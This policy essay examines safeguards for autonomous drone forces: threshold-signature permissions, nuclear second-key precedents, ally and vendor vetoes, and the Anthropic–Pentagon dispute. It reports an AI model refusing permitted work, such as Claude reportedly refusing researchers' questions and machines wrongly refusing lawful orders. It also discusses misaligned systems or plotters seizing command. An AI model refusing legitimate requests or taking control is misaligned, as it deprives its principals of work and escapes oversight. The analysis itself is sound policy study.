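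American doctrine already anticipates attacks that no human approves individually. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes targeting guidance revised in April 2026. The guidance envisions moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which leaves open which decisions are critical.

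### Decisions that affect many attacks

Five kinds of decision are rare enough for a quorum to examine and have large effects:

- activating a large autonomous force,
- widening the area where it may attack or the classes of target,
- changing its rules of engagement, the orders that state when it may use force,
- installing a software update,
- transferring command of it to someone else.

The drones in the example would propose 3,600 attacks in six hours. If two people each spent an hour deciding whether to activate them, their combined time would average two seconds per attack. The approvers would not know about any particular attack, but they could ask whether the area contained civilians, how the software had performed in similar places and whether the reported enemy was really there.

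A rule that requires a second key for large activations must apply to the running total, not just to each order. Otherwise, a commander who needed a second key to activate 1,000 drones could activate 9,000 without one, in ten batches of 900.

Software updates belong on the list because an update can change everything else, including what the drones recognize as a target. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the Pentagon has required human review and approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions since September 8, 2026. As MeriTalk describes the rule, one reviewer could be enough. Requiring two people to approve every update could leave drones useless for hours after an enemy changed its jamming. An army could let one person approve changes to the radio and require two for changes to target recognition or the lock. The designers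 would have to keep those parts separate so that a radio update could not alter target recognition or the lock.

A transfer of command needs protection for a similar reason. If an intruder forged a transfer that made him the drones' commander, they would accept his later orders without any further forgery.

Reducing a force's authority can usually require fewer people's approval than expanding it. One authenticated person could stop an attack or remove a class of targets, although an enemy who obtained that person's key could use it to halt a defense.

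### Authority that armies already give in advance

Air-defense units have long separated permission to fight from the decision to fire at a particular aircraft. American commanders give them one of three weapons control statuses. Under *weapons hold*, a crew may fire only in self-defense or on a formal order. Under *weapons tight*, it may also fire at aircraft it has identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly.

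Suppose a unit tracks 100 aircraft and identifies 60 as hostile and 30 as friendly, leaving ten unidentified. Changing the weapons control status from "tight" to "free" exposes those ten to attack, and any of them could be an airliner with a broken transponder. The change takes one short order, after which the crew needs no further permission to fire. An army could require a second key for this change when software will choose the targets, because any misidentification could then lead to an attack before a crew had a chance to notice the mistake.

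The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, applies at an earlier stage. Issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, it calls for appropriate human judgment and requires certain weapons to pass a review by senior officials. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. The directive exempts autonomous cyber systems, a Pentagon official confirmed to DefenseScoop (2023).

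In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either no program had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review for those that did. As of June 2026, the department still revealed little about how it applied the directive, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The law gives Congress a limited check, since the department may already have fielded a weapon by the time it reports a waiver. According to the AGORA database, the department must notify the defense committees within 30 days of a waiver, explain the reason for it and say how long it is expected to last.

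Even a thorough review covers the weapon rather than each operation. It can show that a type of drone is reliable enough to field, but it doesn't determine who must agree when a commander activates 3,000 of them near a city.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision, especially if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Fakti.bg's summary from late September still described the January 2023 version, so the Pentagon had probably missed the deadline or not published the new text.

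Congress was working on its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate proposal and a House version that gave the Pentagon more freedom. It describes final passage as uncertain.

Any legal requirement for a second key would depend on how the directive defines an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. A rule limited to autonomous weapons might not cover drones whose operators choose every target from a software-generated list. A rule based on the number of weapons and the area they can reach would be harder to avoid.

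### Proposals for controlling the whole force

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), an article for the research organization Forethought, explains why activation deserves so much protection. In a human army, orders pass through many people who can question, delay or refuse them. Automation has begun to remove those people at the bottom of the hierarchy. One pilot may direct several drones, and later a human may direct only a lead drone, which directs a swarm. If this continues up the hierarchy, a hacker, a coup plotter or a misaligned system could gain control of a large part of the army by taking over a few posts near the top.

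Torges draws on nuclear command to propose three kinds of safeguard. *Integrity of command* means that the force acts only on genuine orders, which requires authentication and well-protected command systems. *Containment* means limiting how much of the force any one commander or computer can reach, and avoiding any weakness shared by the whole force. *Soundness of command* means checking the order itself, either by requiring more than one party to agree before the force is committed or by allowing people or systems lower in the chain of command to refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

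He expects governments to adopt integrity and containment more readily than soundness, because both protect a commander's control. Soundness restricts the commander, who usually has to agree to it. That seems right for integrity, but containment may also meet resistance, because a general who can move the entire force with one order may not want to give ten separate orders.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests giving permission more carefully through "advance control directives", modeled on the documents in which patients set out the treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would first work with a system in training, exercises and simulations. The simulations would slow down the decisions of a fast system, such as a cyber defense, and speed up those of a slow one, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol, so that people could examine them at a human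 pace. The commanders would then record what the system is permitted to do later.

Devitt proposes only a method and leaves others to set the legal and ethical limits. A directive also has the usual weakness of orders given to a machine in advance, since a drone may not notice that something unexpected has happened, whereas a patient's doctor can.

There must also be a way to withdraw permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which is about AI agents in general, proposes that revoking an agent's authority should cancel every credential derived from it. In a military, if a headquarters lost its authority, the lead drones it had authorized would lose theirs, and so would the swarms below them. An unauthorized copy of an agent would have no valid credential, so the organizations it dealt with would refuse it. This works for payments because a bank can reject them, but the people at a drone's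 target can't reject an attack, so the weapon itself must check that its credential is still valid.

A *kill switch* disables a weapon after someone has activated it. If the signal does not arrive, the weapon keeps working, whereas a weapon with a permissive action link stays locked until it receives a code. A country could build either device into the weapons it exports, so that a militia could not use captured ones for long. A lock that needs a new code every month would be more dependable than a kill switch, because the exporter would not have to send a signal to the stolen weapon.

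Buyers have good reason to object to both exporter-held codes and kill signals. The exporter might withhold the code in a dispute, and an enemy who discovered the kill signal could disable the buyer's army. The United States takes the same view of its own systems, and NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. That requirement would rule out giving a supplier the second key, but not dividing control among the government's own officials.

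AI companies provide a closer example of how to divide control over acts that nobody can undo, because a stolen AI model, like a launched missile, cannot be recalled. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for companies that develop advanced models, calls for dual authorization of critical operations on the most sensitive models. It also requires two-person integrity for unescorted access to the most secure areas.

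### A permission that several people sign

An army could combine these ideas in a signed permission. Suppose it has 5,000 drones in ten groups of 500. Each drone carries its group's public key, and the matching private key is split among *n* people so that any *k* of them can together sign a permission (a *threshold signature*).

The method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the private key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to sign. A computer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. The three holders receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. The first two holders could find the key by calculating the height at x = 0, which is 2 × 11 − 15 = 7. Either of them alone would learn nothing about the key, because a line from any starting height can pass through a single point. To require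 *k* holders, the computer uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, which takes *k* points to determine.

The holders can sign without putting the key together. In one method, the signature is *h* raised to the power of the private key, where *h* is computed from the text of the order. The first holder sends *h*¹¹ and the second sends *h*¹⁵. Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives *h*²² ÷ *h*¹⁵ = *h*⁷, the same signature the whole key would have produced. Real keys are enormous numbers, and the calculation uses a special kind of arithmetic, so working back from a signature to the key is infeasible.

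The procedure would then have five steps:

1. The holders create their shares together, so that no single computer ever has the whole key.
2. A commander drafts a permission that names the drone group, the area, the target class, the start and expiry times, and the number of attacks each drone may make.
3. Each holder examines the evidence separately, and those who agree sign. Software combines *k* partial signatures into one.
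4. A small lock on each drone, separate from its AI system, checks the signature and closes the firing circuit only within the stated area, time and number of attacks.
5. If a drone loses contact, it may continue under its current permission until that expires. It then stops attacking, and no silence or failure can extend the permission.

The lock can enforce the limits on time and number of attacks with a clock and a counter. It can also enforce the limit on area by checking the drone's position, though an enemy might fake the navigation signal. But it cannot distinguish a landing ship from a ferry, so the limit on target classes still depends on the AI system.

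A threshold signature is as short as an ordinary one, which helps on a weak radio link. It doesn't show which holders signed, so the army needs a separate record for investigators. When a holder leaves, the others can issue new shares without changing the key on every drone. But the old shares still work with each other, so enough former holders who kept theirs could sign a permission.

Giving each group of drones its own key-holders makes losing most of the force much less likely, though it doesn't reduce the average loss. Suppose an enemy has a 1% chance of gaining control of any one set of key-holders. If the same people sign for all ten groups, the enemy has a 1% chance of taking all 5,000 drones. If each group has different key-holders and their failures are independent, the chance of losing at least one group rises to about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), but the chance of losing more than half the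 force falls to about one in five billion. The average loss is 50 drones in both cases. Most governments would accept more small losses to avoid a catastrophic one. The benefit would disappear if all ten groups ran software with the same flaw, which is why Torges includes shared weaknesses under containment.

The expiry time involves a similar choice. Suppose a drone flies for six hours on one permission, and its commander decides at a random moment to call off the attack while jamming prevents her from reaching it. The drone remains free to attack for another three hours on average. With one-hour permissions, the average falls to half an hour, but the drone needs five renewals by radio. If each renewal has a 90% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the drone has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of staying in action for all six hours.

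Some parts of this arrangement exist, but there is no public record of a military testing the whole:

| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Weapons control statuses | In use |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | In force, with few public details |
| Human approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical software | In force since September |
| Threshold signatures | In civilian use, for example to protect cryptocurrency, with no publicly known use on weapons |
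| Dual authorization for sensitive AI models | Draft standard for companies |
| Advance control directives and Torges's safeguards for AI-run forces | Proposed |

The proposed American command might be an opportunity to test such a system. It would supply drones to the whole military, so it could fit them all with the same lock, though any flaw in that lock would then be in every drone. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that some of the powers Hegseth wants may require legislation, and that a Senate bill would authorize a similar command under another name.

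### An invasion across a strait

Suppose an island fears invasion by a much larger neighbor, as Taiwan does, and satellites show troops boarding ships across the strait. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, so a fleet moving at 28 kilometers an hour would need more than four and a half hours to cross. In that time, three of five key-holders could examine the images and sign a permission for four of the island's ten drone groups to attack landing ships and their escorts. The permission would last 12 hours and apply only within a set area on the island's side of the strait.

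Crews load the permission by cable before takeoff, so jamming cannot block it. The drones then choose individual ships without further approval. If the fleet is only on an exercise and never enters the area, the drones do not attack it. The area limit thus protects against a mistake that all the key-holders may have made.

Missiles would reach the island within minutes, before a quorum could approve a response, so air-defense units would have to fire under a status their commander had already set. That is easier to justify than an early attack on ships, because a system that shoots down incoming missiles can do less damage by mistake, provided airliners have left the area.

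Two hours later, reports suggest that civilian ferries are carrying soldiers, and the key holders face a harder decision about whether to add ferries to the target class. If they do, jamming may keep the new permission from reaching drones already in the air, but crews can load it onto the next ones to take off. The delay might let some soldiers land, but without the second key, one false report could have exposed every ferry in the strait to attack.

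The enemy would also try to kill the key-holders. If each of the five were available 80% of the time, at least three would be available about 94% of the time, but only if one attack could not reach several of them, so they would need to be in different places and use different communications. The island could appoint more holders, but that would give the enemy more people to bribe or threaten.

Under a strict form of positive control, the drones would stay on the ground during an invasion if too few key holders survived. To prepare for this, the government could give a local commander a narrow permission, signed in advance, that perhaps covers only landing ships within a few kilometers of the beach. As with any predelegation, the commander might act on a false warning. But the lock would prevent the commander from attacking ports on the mainland, whereas a general with predelegated nuclear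 weapons could have struck another country.

Jamming causes a more serious problem than delay. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that autonomy is most useful in conditions, such as lost communications, where current AI is most fragile and no human can step in. ARI wants Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement in lethal decisions. Expiry times and area limits reduce the damage an isolated drone can do, but they don't help it recognize civilian vessels such as ferries. An army that expects heavy jamming should therefore approve fewer target classes, despite the temptation to approve more.

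### Unrest at home

Suppose the same country is at peace, and crowds fill the capital after a disputed election. The president claims that armed rebels are hiding among them and orders two groups of drones to the city. In a human army, thousands of soldiers would receive the order, and some might refuse to fire. Drones would not refuse, so a few key-holders would have to provide that check instead.

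Operations on the country's own territory could require a separate permission with a higher threshold, such as four of five key holders, so that any two could block an order by refusing. If the permission expired every few hours, the president would have to obtain the holders' consent again, and by then they might have seen that the crowd targeted by the order was unarmed. Each permission could also activate only part of the force, which would limit the damage if the president persuaded or coerced enough holders.

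The president could instead replace the holders, or order a software update that moved the boundary of the protected area, so both changes would also need the quorum's consent. Even then, the lock would control only attacks. The president could still use unarmed drones to track protesters, and might have loyal police to arrest them. Whether the holders would dare to refuse depends on who appoints them and who can dismiss them.

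A domestic restriction could also hinder defense against an invasion. If enemy troops landed, the drones would need the homeland permission to fight them on the beaches, and it might be hard to reach four of the five holders. The government could exclude a thinly populated strip of coast from the restriction, but it would face a difficult choice if the capital were on the coast.

### When a rival has no second key

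A government may worry that it will lose to a rival whose drones attack without human approval. The revised American targeting doctrine cites rivals' progress in AI as one reason the United States may need fully autonomous systems. Governments also don't seem close to agreeing on a shared rule. Fakti.bg reports that in September 2026 American and Russian diplomats removed several requirements from a draft United Nations text, including one that a person check certain AI-identified targets before a strike.

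How much a second key disadvantages a country depends on which decisions need it. A country that required two approvals for every shot would miss many targets when fighting a rival that required none. If it required them only to activate the force, it might lose half an hour, when a large attack is usually preceded by hours or days. The same delay would do more harm in a surprise raid, so the permissions for local defense have to be ready beforehand.

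Some of the safeguards would be useful even if the rival adopted none. Authentication stops the rival from turning a country's drones against it, and containment limits the loss if authentication fails. A rival that skipped both to save time would have a faster force, but one that was easier to hijack. The second approval is the only one of the safeguards that restrains a country's own commander, and its main benefit during unrest at home does not depend on what foreign governments do.

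## Who holds the second key, and who checks the top commander

A second approval restrains a commander only if the person who gives it can refuse. In American nuclear procedure, many steps below the president require two people, but nobody has to agree with the president's decision to attack. The two-person rule therefore guards against a rogue officer or technician, but not against a mistake by the president, which could do the most harm.

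### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown with the rescue service in Vietnam, was training to join a Minuteman missile crew when he asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". The Air Force took him off the course. Unsatisfied with the answers he got, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership". It told a board of inquiry that a launch officer has no need to know whether an order is lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him, and his career ended in 1975.

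Accounts differ on whether Hering would have obeyed a real order. General Russell Dougherty claimed that Hering had always attached conditions to his promise to turn the key. Hering insisted that he had been willing to follow orders and only wanted to hear about the checks on the president, which he assumed had to exist.

The Air Force had a reasonable case against letting crews judge the president. Crews know almost nothing about why an order has come, and an enemy might doubt a deterrent that depended on the opinions of junior officers. Both reasons support putting the check higher up, among people with more information, but there was no check there either. The procedure only verifies the president's identity and doesn't assess whether the president is fit to decide.

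### Sole authority and the bills to limit it

Defenders of sole authority mainly argue that it is faster. If missiles are on their way, a president may have less than ten minutes to decide, and a second person might be asleep, dead or out of contact. But as Shanahan notes, leaders in other scenarios may have days or weeks. A president who wants to use nuclear weapons first usually also chooses when, so the speed argument is weak in the case that worries critics most.

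The other main argument is that requiring a general's consent would weaken civilian control, because an unelected officer could overrule the elected president on a question of war. That is a good reason not to give the military a veto, but it doesn't rule out giving one to Congress, which is also elected and has the constitutional power to declare war.

The main proposal is the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, a U.S. Congress bill from Senator Edward Markey and six colleagues. It would forbid spending federal money on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. A strike would count as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had confirmed to the president "that there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or certain allies.

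The bill would therefore give Congress a key to starting a nuclear war and have two officials confirm that one had begun. Those officials would probably hear the same briefing, so a convincing false picture could mislead both. The bill doesn't define a strike, so it is unclear when one "has been" carried out. If a strike happens only when a weapon arrives, the president would need Congress's approval to respond to missiles still in the air, and a false warning could not lead to a lawful launch. If a strike begins when the enemy launches, a false warning that convinced both officials would restore the president's sole authority.

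The commentator David Sirota argues in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* that the bill's ban on funding would also give military leaders grounds to reject a first-strike order that comes without proof of Congress's consent. This might work at the Pentagon command center, where officers would know whether Congress had voted. A missile crew would not know unless the launch message had to contain a code that only Congress could release, which the bill does not require.

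Neither chamber has acted on the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act. According to Council for Livable World's *Senator Markey and Rep. Lieu Introduce the Restricting First Use of Nuclear* (2017), the first version dates from 2016, when Barack Obama was president, and applied to all presidents. The sponsors reintroduced it in 2017, 2023 and 2025. In June 2026 Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker, listed no action on the Senate bill after it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. In May 2026 another tracker, WTFVote, listed the House version as in committee too. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

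### When nobody is left to refuse

Nuclear forces need few people to carry out an order, but conventional armies have needed thousands. Torges describes how armies combine a general duty to obey with a little discretion. A subordinate may question an order that doesn't fit what the unit can see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful". Automation is reducing that discretion as drones replace people who could have hesitated.

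Human refusal was never reliable. Hering lost his career merely for asking a question. *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto, 2026) recalls the Crimean War of 1854, when a British commander on a ridge sent his cavalry a vague order to recover some guns. The officers in the valley could see only a heavily fortified Russian battery. They charged it anyway, and 278 of 670 men were killed or wounded. Getto uses the charge to show that the commander and his men couldn't see the same things, but it also shows that trained soldiers may obey an order that looks senseless.

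Refusal probably matters most when a leader uses an army against the country's own people, because the soldiers can see whom they would be shooting. Suppose 100 soldiers are ordered to fire on a peaceful crowd, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). One refusal would not stop the other 99, but others might follow, and the leader would have to worry about witnesses. If the leader instead sent 100 drones running a program that always complies, none would refuse.

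In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could replace those others. They describe three dangers: AI systems might be loyal to a head of state or company rather than to the institution, someone might build a secret loyalty into them, or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself. The safeguards they propose include rules against AI helping anyone seize power, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several parties.

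The argument is about systems more capable than today's, and there is no known case of such a coup. Plotters would still need people to fuel, arm and repair their drones. But a mechanic who loads a drone may not know where it is going, so a mechanic's power to refuse is a much weaker safeguard than the refusal of a soldier facing the crowd.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If software replaces soldiers, designers could try to give it the soldiers' duty to refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and his coauthors propose that developers build AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. They think the case is especially strong for agents that exercise government power. The law could impose duties on such agents without treating them as persons with rights.

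This kind of refusal would work much better against a clearly unlawful order, such as one to kill prisoners, than against one whose legality depends on disputed facts. In the earlier example of unrest after an election, the president claims that armed rebels are hiding in the crowd. If the drones' intelligence feed includes the same claim, they may classify an attack as lawful.

Copies of one program also refuse or comply together. If the program recognizes 95% of unlawful orders, the whole force obeys the other 5%. If it wrongly refuses 1% of lawful orders, the whole force stops each time, whereas an army can keep fighting when 1% of its soldiers wrongly refuse.

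Critics object that a machine able to refuse becomes a key-holder that nobody elected or appointed. The Pentagon raised a version of this worry in a dispute over the AI company Anthropic, arguing that lives could be lost if the company's model, Claude, refused to cooperate during an operation. A federal appeals court found that concern reasonable, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge had called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing.

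The objection is correct, but it doesn't settle whether machines should be allowed to refuse orders. A machine that obeys every order leaves the commander with the only key. If a machine may refuse, whoever writes the refusal rule and trains the machine on it effectively holds the second key, so the rule should be decided publicly. A legislature could set narrow grounds for refusal, and the military could test on recorded cases how often the machine wrongly refuses. A machine that refuses an order should only hold, never take some other action.

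The force also needs a way to override mistaken refusals. A refusal is only a warning if the commander can override it alone. It becomes a check only if someone outside the commander's control must agree to the override, and the force then still needs a human second key-holder. An enemy could also exploit the rule, for example by painting a hospital's emblem on an arms depot, though the same trick works on human soldiers who obey the laws of war.

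### Six candidates

A useful second key-holder, whether a person or a body, must be able to disagree with the commander without losing the position. The key-holder must also answer in time and have some reason to refuse a bad order, and the public must accept the key-holder's right to a say.

| Candidate | Independence | Legitimacy | Speed | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second officer | Low if the commander controls promotion | Good for verifying an order, weak for vetoing an elected leader | Minutes | To obey, because refusal may end a career |
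| Cabinet member | Low if the leader can dismiss the member | Moderate | Minutes | To stay in favor |
| Legislature | High, unless the leader's party controls it | High | Days, or perhaps hours for a small committee | To avoid blame, which may mean not voting at all |
| Court | High if judges have secure tenure | High on legality, low on strategy | Usually weeks or months | To defer to the military in wartime |
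| Ally | High, unless it depends on the leader's protection | High for shared weapons and its own territory | Minutes if its officer is present | To stay out of a war it did not choose |
| Vendor | Moderate, because it can be replaced | Low | Immediate if the limit is in the model | To protect both its reputation and its sales |

Every candidate for the second key has weaknesses, so the choice should depend on the decision. A second officer is well suited to confirming that an order is genuine but poorly suited to stopping a president. A cabinet member has more standing, but a president who can dismiss the defense secretary can look for a more compliant replacement. Replacing the secretary would still take time, which could matter if no missiles were in flight.

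A legislature has the best claim to the second key for a planned first strike or the use of an autonomous force at home. It could let a small committee from several parties act quickly on its behalf, although a leader might then pressure those few members.

Courts are better at reviewing a standing rule than a particular attack. In April 2026 the appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's action against Anthropic while the case went on. The court weighed the company's financial losses against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If judges hesitate to manage how the military obtains AI, they would be even less willing to approve targets.

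### An ally with a key

Allies have held real second keys before. From 1959 to 1963, Britain's Royal Air Force operated American Thor missiles that needed two keys. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The officers answered to different governments, so neither country's leader could order the other country's officer to turn his key, or dismiss him for refusing. But the British key covered only those missiles, and the American president had many other nuclear weapons that no ally could block.

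Autonomous weapons on a shared network raise the problem again, because an attack may involve one country's sensors, another's drones and a third's commander. Oktenli (2026) argues in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO has made its members' machines work together without settling whose rules apply. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement, made by a coalition that has since left power, rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control. American policy allows lethal autonomous weapons with "appropriate levels of human judgment". If a German radar guides an American drone to a target, Germany might learn only afterward that it had taken part in an attack its own rules forbade.

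Oktenli proposes that each country declare in machine-readable form what it requires before a lethal attack. The shared system would apply the most restrictive declared rule and record which rule it used, and the countries would practice handling disagreements in exercises. In the example, the drone would wait for a human because Germany requires one, and investigators could later confirm that it had waited.

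This would keep a cautious ally from being drawn into an attack without its knowledge, but it would also give every participant a veto. A country under missile attack would be unlikely to accept waiting for the strictest member to approve, so the allies would need a separate rule for self-defense. A member that disliked the restrictions could also get around them by using its own drones on its own network.

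A declared rule is also weaker than a Thor key, because it is a setting that whoever runs the network could change. The rule would become a real key if the weapons required the ally's cryptographic signature, as in the threshold scheme described earlier. Even then, the ally would need its own information. Wei and Shu note that NATO has acquired the Maven Smart System, which American forces also use, so officers from two countries could be looking at the same wrong information.

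### A vendor that says no

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how far a company can limit what a military does with its product. The military had begun using Claude in connection with operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon then wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* recounts that the company asked for exceptions for fully autonomous weapons, because it did not think current models were reliable enough, and for mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights.

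On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3 Defense Secretary Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which allowed the Pentagon to bar its products from military contracts. The company sued in two courts, and they disagreed:

- On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled against the designation under one law, calling it "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.
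- On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. It held that this law doesn't require any malicious intent. Steptoe reports that the court did not dispute the California judge's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive.

The government's case is about who commands the military. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. An officer planning an attack does need to know whether the software will work, and voters don't choose who runs a software company.

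Seventeen former national security officials asked the full appeals court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue that Hegseth announced the decision before completing the review the law requires, and that such punishment would discourage developers from building in safeguards. How much control the company had is also in some doubt. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court still found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

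Anthropic's two exceptions, for autonomous weapons and surveillance, should be treated differently. A model's developer has relevant knowledge about the technical question of whether it is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, though the military could test the developer's claim. Legislatures and courts should decide whether surveillance violates people's rights, and a company's view has no special authority on that question.

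The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the government urged the court to refuse on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Meanwhile, the company remained excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies.

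Whoever wins, a vendor's limit is closer to a condition of sale than to a second key, because it covers a type of use and the company doesn't examine the evidence for a particular attack. To do that, the company would need access to secret war plans, which few governments would or should allow.

A buyer can also replace the vendor. By May 1 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. In September it was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Wei and Shu recommend designing military systems so that a mission can continue if one supplier withdraws or changes its policy. That is sensible for the military, but to the extent it works, it limits what any one company can prevent by refusing.

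Several companies with the same limit would be harder to replace than one. OpenAI also says its Pentagon contracts bar using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If every leading developer set this limit, private companies would in effect set military policy, and the government's complaint would be stronger. Getto argues that the law should set the limits, rather than the Pentagon or Silicon Valley alone. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

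### Why commanders resist some checks

Commanders lose nothing when a force can reject forged orders, but they give up some power when it can also reject their real ones. Torges expects commanders to resist checks on their real orders, and the history of nuclear weapons fits that expectation. President Kennedy ordered locks on nuclear weapons held by troops and allies, and presidents have a code card that protects them from impostors. But bills to restrain the president's own decision to use nuclear weapons have made little progress in ten years.

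Leaders can have legitimate reasons for resisting a second key. Voters will blame the president if a defense fails, even if someone else withheld consent, and a shared decision makes it harder to tell who was responsible. But a leader who trusts his own judgment may still worry about a successor's. A legislature can also use its control of funding to require a second key before a new force enters service, which is easier than taking away a power that a commander already has.

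A second key also protects the commander against forged orders, since an enemy who stole the commander's signing key would still need the other one. This gives even a reluctant commander a reason to accept a second signature.

But the commander could get all of that protection by giving the second key to a loyal aide. The aide would stop a thief but approve whatever the commander wanted. To restrain the commander as well, a law would have to specify who appoints the second key-holder and prevent the commander from dismissing that person for refusing.
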